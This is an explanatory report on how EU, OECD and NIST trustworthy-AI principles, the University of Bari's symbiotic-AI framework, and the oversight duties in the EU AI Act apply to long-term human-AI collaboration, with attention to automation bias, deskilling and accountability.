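# Adapting trustworthy AI principles to close human-AI collaboration

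## What the official guidelines ask, and what close collaboration changes

Official guidelines call artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy when it meets a set list of legal, ethical and technical requirements. One of the best-known lists comes from an expert group set up in June 2018 by the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU). The group wrote mainly about systems that people use or oversee, or that judge people, such as a program that ranks job applicants or one that flags suspicious payments for a clerk. Much work with AI is now a closer collaboration. A programmer may spend months on the same software with an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools and accounts to carry out multi-step tasks). The agent stores notes on the programmer's preferences, while the programmer learns which jobs to hand over and stops checking some of them. Regulators, engineers and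 ethicists in aviation, medicine, robotics and other fields have begun to work out what the principles mean in such settings.

### The European guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a December 2018 draft, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines, which are not binding, call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. They cover lawfulness only briefly because the group took existing legal duties for granted, as Pratesi and Straccia explain in *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

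The guidelines rest on four ethical principles. Respect for human autonomy rules out systems that coerce, deceive or manipulate people. It also means designers should divide work between people and machines so that people keep real choices. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical integrity, and calls for special care where one side has more power or information than the other, as between employers and employees. Fairness covers how benefits and costs are distributed, as well as freedom from bias. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for, what it can do and, as far as possible, why it produced a given decision. People need this information to contest a decision properly.

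From these principles the group derived seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and someone can intervene in what the system does.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system withstands attacks and faults, has a fallback plan, and is accurate, reliable and reproducible.
- Privacy and data governance: operators protect personal data and control its quality and who has access to it.
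- Transparency: developers can trace and explain results, and users know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom it affects.
- Societal and environmental well-being: developers weigh the effects on society, other living beings and future generations.
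- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

The guidelines also contained a draft checklist, which organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI published the final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), on 17 July 2020. It turns the seven requirements into questions for organisations to answer themselves. Nobody checks the answers, and the group does not guarantee that a system with good answers meets the requirements.

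Several of the questions already concern the relationship between a person and a system. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether users could over-rely on the system, whether it risks creating attachment or addictive behaviour, and whether it could lead to deskilling, in which people lose an ability because they leave the task to a machine. Each question has a follow-up about countermeasures, usually a single line such as "Did you take measures to counteract de-skilling risks?" The list gives no guidance on which measures work.

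ALTAI has more detail on human oversight, meaning a person's ability to follow, question, correct and stop what an AI system does. It describes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during design and then monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social effects, and decides whether and when to use it. The group concedes that intervening in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable. It adds that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs.

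### The OECD and NIST lists

Other bodies arrived at much the same list. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, compared ten reviews of AI ethics documents, the largest covering 200 guidelines, and found a counterpart for each of the seven European requirements. They also found one frequent theme missing from the European list, professional responsibility, which concerns the conduct of people who build and deploy AI.

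Two of the other lists are especially influential. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes ALTAI. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks on 26 January 2023. NIST describes it as a voluntary aid to organisations that design, develop or use AI. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

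| EU requirement (2019) | OECD principle (2024 text) | NIST characteristic (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Within "rule of law, human rights and democratic values" | None of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Within the human rights principle | Privacy-enhanced |
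| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Within the human rights principle | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None of its own |
| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

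The lists agree most closely on technical matters. Only the European list has a separate heading for oversight, the principle that has most to do with how a person and a system work together. The OECD mentions oversight as one safeguard among others, and NIST deals with it in its advice on organisational roles.

The American column may change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the published version, but it is being revised, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 has already changed the terminology by directing federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page that dates from 2017, now uses the new term.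 Legal definitions have not changed for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*.

### Reliable, safe and trustworthy

Writers on collaboration with AI often shorten these lists to three words, "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy," which come from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) made these the goal of design and tied each word to a different kind of work.

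In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system will work as intended under stated conditions for a stated time. Shneiderman attributes it to technical practices: audit trails like civil aviation's flight recorders, benchmark tests, and continuous review of data as the context of use changes. The High-Level Expert Group on AI sets a harder standard by calling a system reliable only if it behaves as expected "even for novel inputs", which drops the stated conditions that the engineering probability depends on.

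Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which is different from reliability. A lift stuck on the ground floor with its doors open is safe although it does not work, while a power saw with no guard is dangerous even if it starts every time. Shneiderman traces safety to how managers run an organisation, for instance whether staff can report problems and whether a board reviews near misses. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of poor safety management. Its automatic flight-control software depended on a single sensor. The designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to switch to manual override.

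Trustworthiness is the least technical of the three. ALTAI's closest term is dependability, an older engineering term for "the ability to deliver services that can justifiably be trusted". "Justifiably" means that there must be grounds for the trust. In Shneiderman's account, independent bodies supply those grounds, such as regulators, certification companies, auditors, and insurers who pay when a product fails. Shneiderman chose "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people trust some systems that do not deserve it.

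### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) defines trustworthiness as a property of the AI system and trust as an attitude of the person who uses it. Reliance is distinct from both and means acting on the system's output.

A car's satellite navigation shows the difference between trustworthiness, trust and reliance. The device's trustworthiness depends on whether its maps are current and its position is accurate. Trust is the driver's belief about the device, and it may be too high or too low. Reliance is acting on the device's directions, for example by taking the turn it shows. A driver lost in a foreign city at night may rely on the device without trusting it much, while a commuter who trusts it completely may never switch it on. Overreliance is acting on a system's output when it is wrong or when one can no longer check it. A driver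 who follows the device onto a flooded road overrelies on it. A driver who has followed it for ten years and no longer knows the city well enough to notice a bad route also overrelies on it, even when the route is good.

Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches a system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as relying on a system in conditions where it is unsafe, and too little leads people not to use a good system. Duenser and Douglas add that trust applies to both the technology and the company behind it, and that people may have to use a product at work even if they distrust its maker.

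Guidelines on trustworthy AI set requirements for the system, but they can't ensure that users trust it appropriately. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with AI ethics principles. Transparency and explainability came up in 108 of them, often on the assumption that explanations build trust. The experimental results were mixed. Explanations made people more willing to trust in some studies, while transparency lowered trust in others. More trust is also an improvement only where people trusted too little before. A developer can therefore fully meet the transparency requirement without bringing users' trust any closer to what the system merits.

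Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and overreliance is the behavior that results. Psychologists usually distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Design can worsen the bias. Shneiderman points to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which was in use during a fatal crash in 2016. The name "Autopilot" suggests more than the system can do, and the designers let drivers ignore warnings to watch the road.

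### What close collaboration is

Close human-AI collaboration is continuing work by a person and an AI system on a shared task, in which each adjusts to the other. It differs from using a tool and from supervising an automatic system. Someone using a spelling checker decides on every correction, and the checker works the same way however long they use it. An operator in a chemical plant's control room sets targets, monitors the process and steps in when something goes wrong. A programmer and an AI agent working closely together do neither for long. Each builds on what the other has just produced, and the division of work shifts as they go.

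Such an arrangement fits poorly on older scales of automation. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed ten levels in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Each step up takes control away from the person. Shneiderman objects that control and automation are separate quantities and that a good design can have plenty of both. A surgical robot, for example, lets a surgeon make finer cuts than by hand. Neither scheme was built for long collaborations, in which a pair may work at level 4 in January and at level 7 in June without anyone having decided on the change.

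Researchers often call the person and the system together a human-AI team, and they judge the performance or safety of the team as a whole. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, criticize the usual definitions as too abstract to distinguish a teammate from a tool, but their review identifies two features that an observer could check. The first is interdependence. In pooled work, members contribute without interacting; in sequential work, one must finish before the next begins; in reciprocal work, two members go back and forth; and in intensive work, all members work together at once. The second feature is lifespan. An ad hoc team forms for one event and disbands, while a long-term team continues. In these terms, close collaboration is long-term and either reciprocal or intensive, and it also requires mutual adjustment. The European aviation regulator distinguishes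 levels of teamwork in its own way, and Shneiderman denies that computers can be teammates at all, but the definition does not depend on the word "teammate".

Experiments on such teams study different kinds of team under the same name. Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments in 53 papers into five types, which they call AI Assistant, Ad-hoc Dependency, Ad-hoc Forced Dependency, Paired Equanimity and Group Equanimity, and they doubt that findings transfer freely from one type to another. For close collaboration, the doubt is strongest when teams differ in how long they work together. An experiment in which strangers work with an AI system for an afternoon can show automation bias, but it can hardly show deskilling, which takes longer to develop.

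### Four assumptions under strain

The European guidelines were ahead of much later practice in including questions about attachment and over-reliance. But most of their questions make sense only under certain assumptions about how people and AI systems interact. The expert group did not state these assumptions, so readers have to infer them from what an organisation would need to answer the questions.

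Much of ALTAI assumes that a system stays the same long enough to be tested. Reproducibility, for example, means getting similar results from the same input, but an agent that stores notes from every session rarely receives the same input twice. The High-Level Expert Group on AI recognised part of this difficulty. It asks whether a system continues to learn in use, and whether the organisation has a way to tell when changes merit a new review of robustness and safety. But those questions cover only changes in the system, and in a collaboration the person changes too. If a programmer reads every line in the first month and skims in the sixth, the safety of the work has changed without a software update that could trigger a review.

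All three of ALTAI's arrangements for human oversight need an overseer who is separate from the work, which the programmer is not. By the time the agent proposes a change, the programmer has accepted forty earlier ones that it builds on. The programmer would therefore be judging partly their own work, with an understanding of the code that came largely from the agent's explanations. A stop button still works, but it is harder for the programmer to know when to press it.

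ALTAI's transparency questions ask whether an organisation can trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given decision or recommendation. This works for a single decision that someone can inspect, such as refusing a loan. But software developed over several hundred exchanges does not result from one such decision, and a good explanation of each exchange may still leave it unclear why the whole came out as it did, or who first had the idea that turned out to be a mistake.

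Finally, the guidelines mostly treat the system as the source of harm, through its errors, biases or vulnerability to attack. Harm can also occur when the person and the system are each sound on their own. Suppose the agent leaves the final tests to the programmer, as its instructions allow, and the programmer believes the agent has run them. A fault then reaches customers, even though the code was within the agent's usual error rate and the programmer is competent. ALTAI comes closest to such cases in its glossary, where "redress by design" includes ways to detect and correct wrong decisions by "a perfectly functioning system", but it has no measure of how well the person and the system perform together.

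### Three verdicts

A principle can still be useful when one of its assumptions is strained. For any kind of collaboration, from aircraft cockpits to companion apps, each principle can be classed as carried over, redefined or new. A principle carries over if it applies as written. For example, personal data needs protection from thieves however close the collaboration is. A principle is redefined if it still applies but its meaning changes, as accuracy would if it came to mean the error rate of the programmer and agent together. A principle is new if the 2019 guidelines do not contain it. This is a fairly high bar because ALTAI, the finished form of the checklist in those guidelines, is treated here as part of them. ALTAI already has one-line questions about attachment and deskilling, so neither counts as new, although the questions leave open what anyone should do about either.

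## A research framework: the University of Bari's principles for symbiotic AI

Computer scientists at the University of Bari have tried to write principles specifically for close human-AI collaboration. They study what researchers call symbiotic AI, which is meant to work with people continuously so that each improves the other. Their work is part of Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR), an Italian programme partly funded by the European Union. They adapted an older list of principles and explained most of their changes.

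### Licklider's symbiosis

The American psychologist and computer scientist Licklider (1960) took the term "symbiosis" from biology in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. A small insect pollinates the fig tree, and the insect's larvae feed inside the tree's ovary, so neither species can survive without the other. Licklider wanted a similarly close partnership between people and computers, and distinguished it from two existing arrangements. In the first, the machine extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the second, engineers automate whatever they can, and people do the rest.

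Licklider based part of his case on a record he kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, he spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into a comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that the sample was inadequate, but concluded that machines could do much of this work better. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and display the results.

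Licklider expected human-computer symbiosis to be temporary. He conceded that machines would probably eventually outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking, and cited a study group's estimate that they would do much militarily significant thinking on their own by 1980. That left about 15 years to use symbiosis, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

This division of labour did not require either partner to learn from the other. Mutual adaptation became central only in later work. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces two traditions. One comes from Licklider, who compared the computer to a colleague, and the other from the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 described it as part of a system for amplifying human intellect. Shneiderman's view of AI as a powerful tool continues Engelbart's tradition. Tong reserves "symbiosis" for partners that adapt to each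 other, while noting that many writers use it interchangeably with "augmentation". Tong also overstates Licklider's partnership by calling it co-equal. Licklider gave computers "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition, and left people to set the goals, at least in the early years.

### The Bari definition and a medical example

*From human-centered to symbiotic artificial intelligence* (Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, 2024) gives the Bari group's definition of symbiotic AI. It treats symbiotic AI as a special kind of human-centred AI, which designers develop and test with its users to make it useful, usable, reliable, safe and trustworthy. A symbiotic system must also support a continuing collaboration in which people and AI increase each other's capabilities. People stay in control of decisions, and the collaboration must not reduce their autonomy or the AI's performance.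 The system keeps refining itself on data from its users, who benefit from its better performance and knowledge.

The definition is a little lopsided because it requires the system to learn, while the person need only receive better output. Elsewhere in the same paper, Desolda and colleagues write that symbiotic systems should also give users a way to improve themselves.

The Bari researchers' main example is Rhino-Cyt, a system for doctors who diagnose illness from cells in the lining of the nose. Doctors normally examine these cells under a microscope, which is slow and tiring. Rhino-Cyt uses a neural network to find the cells in a digital image, sort them into nine types and count them. The risk is fairly low, because doctors also rely on other tests and a wrong diagnosis rarely has serious consequences. In a recent redesign, the developers added explanations of the system's classifications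 and let doctors correct both.

Desolda and colleagues nevertheless do not consider Rhino-Cyt fully symbiotic, because doctors still use it as an "oracle" and it does not learn continuously from what they do. The researchers propose adding doctors' decisions to the training data once someone has checked them for errors and bias. The classifier could then adapt as the data change, and doctors could use its explanations to learn to recognise unusual cells.

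The checking step matters because of automation bias. A doctor who accepts a wrong label without looking closely confirms the error, and a system that learns from its users would then learn its own mistake. No one knows whether people's skills grow or shrink over years of such work. Desolda and colleagues surveyed the literature on human-centred AI and found no tools, protocols or studies for assessing long-term effects on people.

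### How the review arrived at four principles

In *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*, Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2025) looked for principles to guide the design of symbiotic systems under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 AI law, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They ran five queries on Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept only papers from 2022 to 2024.

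| Search terms | Papers found |
|---|---|
| "European", "AI" and "act" | 530 |
| The same terms plus "human", "human-centric" or "human-centered" | 223 |
| "Human-centric AI" and "AI Act" | 4 |
| "Symbiotic AI" and "AI Act" | 1 |
| "Intelligent systems" and "AI Act" | 4 |

The searches returned 762 results in total. The team removed 158 duplicates, leaving 604 papers, then excluded 365 based on their titles and keywords. They read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of the remaining 239 and kept 58. The second query only adds a condition to the first, so all 223 of its results should have been duplicates, and it is hard to explain why only 158 were reported. The later reading would probably have caught any remaining duplicates.

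The team next classified the 58 papers by theme. It started with eight principles from a 2020 report by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who had compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other bodies. Calvano and colleagues revised these categories as they read, and ended up with four principles:

- Transparency: the system gives reasons for its output, and people can correctly understand what the output means.
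- Fairness: the system does not treat people differently without good reason, and it gives them accurate and complete information.
- Automation level: people can supervise the system or take an active part in its decisions, depending on the situation.
- Protection: the system safeguards users' privacy, safety and security.

The team then used hierarchical clustering, a method that merges similar groups step by step, to combine the categories into three broader properties: trustworthiness, robustness and sustainability. A robust system performs reliably even in unexpected conditions. Sustainability is mostly about environmental impact. For instance, simpler neural networks need less computing power to train, and they are also easier to understand.

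### What happened to the older principles

| Principle in the 2020 report | Place in the Bari framework |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Fairness, which now includes accurate information |
| Privacy | Part of protection |
| Safety and security | Part of protection |
| Human control of technology | Part of automation level |
| Promotion of human values | No separate place, because it runs through the whole framework |
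| Accountability | No place of its own |
| Professional responsibility | No place of its own |

Transparency, privacy and security carry over to symbiotic AI with little change. Calvano and colleagues point out that security means the same thing for any computer system, with or without AI.

The framework widens fairness to include accurate information. The papers the team placed under this heading include studies of journalism, fraud by chatbots and neuromarketing, and the main concern is that AI could manipulate people. This addition suits close collaboration, because a system that has supplied much of a person's information for months has more opportunities to mislead them than one that ranks a job application once. The 2019 guidelines already reject manipulation, though under respect for human autonomy.

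The team's clearest redefinition is of human control, which is now part of a spectrum from mere oversight of the system to complete control over it. The team used two of ALTAI's three arrangements, human on the loop and human in the loop. It left out the third, human in command, in which a person decides whether to use the system at all.

A spectrum makes sense because people want different amounts of control over different things. But a single scale is open to Shneiderman's objection that more automation need not mean less control. The four principles also include no rule for noticing or approving the gradual shifts along the spectrum in long collaborations.

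Safety is formally part of protection in the framework, but when Calvano and colleagues compare their principles with Shneiderman's, they describe a safe system as one that protects its users, has the right level of automation for the task and behaves fairly. This broader definition is useful for human-AI teams because it makes safety depend partly on how the person and the system divide the work.

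The European expert group used trustworthiness as the overall goal, and Calvano, Curci and colleagues (2024) still stressed its importance for symbiotic systems in *Symbiotic AI*. A year later, the Bari group judged it necessary but not sufficient. In the 2025 account, a system is trustworthy if people can oversee or control it at a suitable level of automation and it treats them fairly and with respect. A well-tested classifier that never changes and from which users learn nothing could meet that description without being symbiotic. Calvano and colleagues also suspect that trustworthiness is prominent in their material partly because the AI Act grew out of earlier documents on trustworthy AI.

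### What the principles leave out

The framework's main weakness is the literature it draws on. The only query that mentioned symbiotic AI returned one paper, and none of the 58 papers in the final set has "symbiotic" or "symbiosis" in its title. Their subjects include autonomous ships, tax authorities, newsrooms and deepfakes. The four principles are therefore mostly a summary of what scholars wrote about the AI Act between 2022 and 2024, and they would apply about as well to a credit-scoring program as to an AI that collaborates with someone over a long period. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the papers come mainly from law and computer science and neglect psychology and behaviour, and that few propose or test technical solutions.

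This probably explains why mutual learning is missing from the four principles, even though it is what makes a system symbiotic. Calvano and colleagues mention it only in their conclusion, where they write that both parties should improve by learning from each other. A developer could therefore follow all four principles and still build a system in which neither the human nor the AI learns from the other.

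The review redefines several existing principles but adds none. Mutual learning would have counted as a new principle because it requires people to improve, whereas a system that leaves their skills unchanged would satisfy ALTAI's question about deskilling. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on human-AI performance in general also neglects the human side.

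The framework also covers accountability only in part. Calvano and colleagues expect designers, developers and operators to take on more responsibility as the law develops, and to build compliance into their systems. They refer twice to a principle of "lawfulness", which is not among the framework's four principles. But accountability in the 2019 guidelines includes audits and redress as well as following the law.

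Close collaboration makes the omission more serious. Licklider expected that the contributions of person and computer would be hard to separate in many operations. Suppose a doctor corrects a classifier, a colleague approves the correction for training, and the updated classifier later makes a mistake as a result. The doctor, the colleague and the developer all contributed to the error, and the four principles give no way to decide who should answer for it. Desolda and colleagues had listed unclear liability among the open problems of human-centred AI a year earlier.

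### The argument against a fixed list

Other researchers at Bari, also in the FAIR programme, doubt that principles alone are enough. In 2024, Carnevale, Lombardi and Lisi argued in *A Human-Centred Approach to Symbiotic AI* that symbiosis calls for an ethics based on relationships and context.

Their argument starts with the word "symbiosis", which in biology means a relationship between living things. AI systems can improve, but according to the paper they have no drive to continue existing, which may be essential to being alive. Comparing kinds of intelligence does not settle whether people can live in symbiosis with AI either, because the answer depends on how intelligence is defined. If it is any organised problem-solving, people already live in symbiosis with their phones. If it requires at least the mind of an animal, symbiosis has to wait for better AI, and if only humans can be intelligent,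 symbiosis with AI is science fiction.

Carnevale and colleagues conclude that no fixed definition of symbiosis will work. They see it as a set of processes that people and machines build up by interacting. The ethical questions then concern both the algorithm and the whole chain of choices and responsibilities around the system. Checking the system against a list of principles would miss much of this. They add that such lists are often too abstract to help developers and are open to misuse.

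As an alternative, they are developing an assessment method that begins by describing five aspects of a system:

- The AI model, including its purpose, its users and the other AI systems it depends on.
- The kind of symbiosis, for example whether it involves the body, one task or several tasks, and how autonomous the system is.
- The data, including where they come from and who has rights over them.
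- Proportionality, or whether the purpose justifies using the system in view of its risks.
- Governance, or who is responsible for each part and how affected groups take part in decisions.

Two of these would fill gaps in the four principles: governance would cover accountability, and proportionality would bring back the question of whether to use a system at all. The method also handles differences between settings better. A wrong cell count in a nasal sample and a missed brain tumour raise the same issues of transparency and protection, but the acceptable risk is different in each case.

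The five aspects are still a list, and they set no standard to meet, so a developer could describe all five accurately without learning whether the system is acceptable. Carnevale and colleagues leave that judgement to later steps, which they were still working out, and do not try the method on an actual system. Some requirements, such as data security, also apply whatever the relationship. The paper's argument is therefore more convincing as a reason to add questions about context than to give up principles. Calvano and colleagues cite it in support of systems that adapt to their context, but they kept a fixed list.

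### From principles to testable criteria

The Bari computer scientists have since made their principles more specific. *FrameSAI* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) adds guidelines under the principles and, under the guidelines, success criteria that an evaluator can check. One guideline on automation level is that people must be able to understand a model's output so that they can change the model's behaviour. One of its criteria is that a user's corrections must lead to verifiable changes in the model's later behaviour, for instance through further training or new rules.

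This criterion covers the system's half of mutual learning. A system that only stored corrections would fail it. The published examples include no equivalent test of whether the user has learned anything.

Another guideline, which requires guiding people towards ethical behaviour when they reconfigure a model, comes closer to a new principle. The 2019 guidelines have no obvious counterpart, because they mostly address the conduct of those who develop and deploy AI. When the system learns from its user, the user becomes a kind of developer and can introduce errors or biases.

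Calvano and colleagues match the criteria to the AI Act's risk levels. For example, a high-risk medical system must explain its output, but the same criterion matters less legally for a minimal-risk system. They also planned criteria for systems of unacceptable risk, which is odd because the Act bans those systems.

Early testing has been small in scale. In June 2026, Calvano, Curci and colleagues reported a trial of 16 criteria with three researchers and two students in *A Pilot Study to Evaluate Success Criteria for Symbiotic AI*. The participants carried out five tasks, such as correcting a diagnosis, on a prototype that detects brain tumours in scans. They then rated the criteria from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and feasibility. Most scores were around 4. The criterion on building ethical guidelines into model reconfiguration scored lowest on clarity and feasibility, averaging 3 on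 each. The group had come closest to a new principle on this same subject.

The participants often commented on the prototype's usability instead of the criteria, and Calvano and colleagues do not consider the results representative. They plan a larger study with more experienced participants. Ratings from a single trial also can't show whether a doctor and a system improve each other over time.

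Two other projects address gaps in the original review. Curci's doctoral research, *Designing Symbiotic AI through a Multidisciplinary Framework*, includes a second literature review, which leaves out the AI Act and examines what influences symbiosis. Curci is also trying out the principles in three case studies, but the final validation is still to come. In *Techniques and Methods to Evaluate Human-Centered Symbiotic AI Systems*, Calvano (2025) is developing measures of how well both the person and the AI system perform. If those measures track a doctor's unaided skill over several months, they could provide the test of human learning that the success criteria lack.

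## A law: human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turned part of the 2019 guidelines into binding rules. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these systems are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. The others are intended for listed purposes, which include hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Staff in those fields may soon do much of their work together with an AI system, but the article fits best where a person supervises the system from outside.

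### From guideline to article

The Act's recitals, which explain its aims but are not binding, credit the expert group. *Recital 27*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the seven requirements and summarises "human agency and oversight" as the principle that AI should be "a tool that serves people", respect their dignity and autonomy, and work in a way that humans can appropriately control and oversee.

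The oversight half of that requirement became Article 14. The other half, agency, is people's ability to make their own informed choices. It has no article of its own, although other provisions, such as the ban on manipulative systems, protect parts of it. Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it has no counterpart to ALTAI's questions about attachment and deskilling. A caseworker's fading knowledge of benefits law would matter under the article only if it put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

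The Act also drops ALTAI's three arrangements for oversight. Article 14 instead requires measures that suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The closest equivalent to having a human in command is the overseer's power not to use the system "in any particular situation", which applies only to individual cases.

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have had overseers "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Lawmakers softened this in the final text to "properly understand" the relevant ones, which is more realistic because nobody fully understands a large neural network.

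### What the provider must make possible

European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts its name on it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

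- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

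The list describes what the provider must enable. Article 14 places no duty on the overseer, so someone who accepts every recommendation for a year does not breach it. The item on automation bias is especially awkward, because a provider can display a warning but can't ensure that anyone keeps it in mind. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias mentioned in the Act, and the legislative history contains no explanation for this.

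Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. Workload is one such cause. A caseworker with forty files a day has little time to question the system's output, and the provider does not set that workload.

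The oversight requirements are also hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. Without such a standard, an inspector can check that a stop button exists but can hardly tell whether anyone would press it in time.

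### What the organisation using the system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The 2021 proposal mentioned competence, training and authority only in a recital. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

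Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep any automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system used for one of the purposes listed in the Act makes or helps make decisions about them.

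Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. The Act describes these workers as "subject to the use" of the system. That phrase fits a warehouse worker whose shifts are assigned by a program better than it fits a caseworker who uses a program to write decisions.

The duty to assign competent overseers is easy to meet on paper. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisation chart and assume this is enough. A chart shows who the overseer is, but not whether that person has ever overruled the system or would get into trouble for doing so.

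### Dates, guidance and standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The postponement is in the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
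|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed purposes, such as hiring or public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules apply to systems on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Changes in how people use a system don't count, so a bank's old system would remain exempt even if staff went from checking every recommendation to approving them in batches.

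The Omnibus also weakened a general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now "support the development" of their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate requirement that high-risk systems have competent and trained overseers remains.

Official guidance is incomplete. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, among others. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own guideline on Article 14. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are not binding. Under them, an organisation could not avoid the rules for high-risk systems by having a person take part in every decision because, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains, human involvement does not alter a system's intended purpose.

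Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose assistant can also count as high-risk if its provider markets it for all kinds of work without consistently excluding high-risk uses. An organisation that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties.

Most of the technical detail will come from European standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one published in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. By late October 2026, only one such standard for the Act had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

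The standard on oversight is still a draft, and the public could comment until 7 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, lists its contents. The draft has three categories of measures: reviewing results afterwards, intervening when an alert sounds, and monitoring continuously. All three best fit a system that works while a person watches or checks later. Other clauses cover overloaded overseers and cases in which nobody could intervene in real time. One clause concerns testing for automation bias, while Article 14 mentions only awareness of it.

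Early criticism of the AI standards may not change their first version. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the usual formal vote after a positive public consultation and to address any comments in the next version. A separate consultation on an international draft, DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), ran until February 2026.

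### An hour with a caseworker

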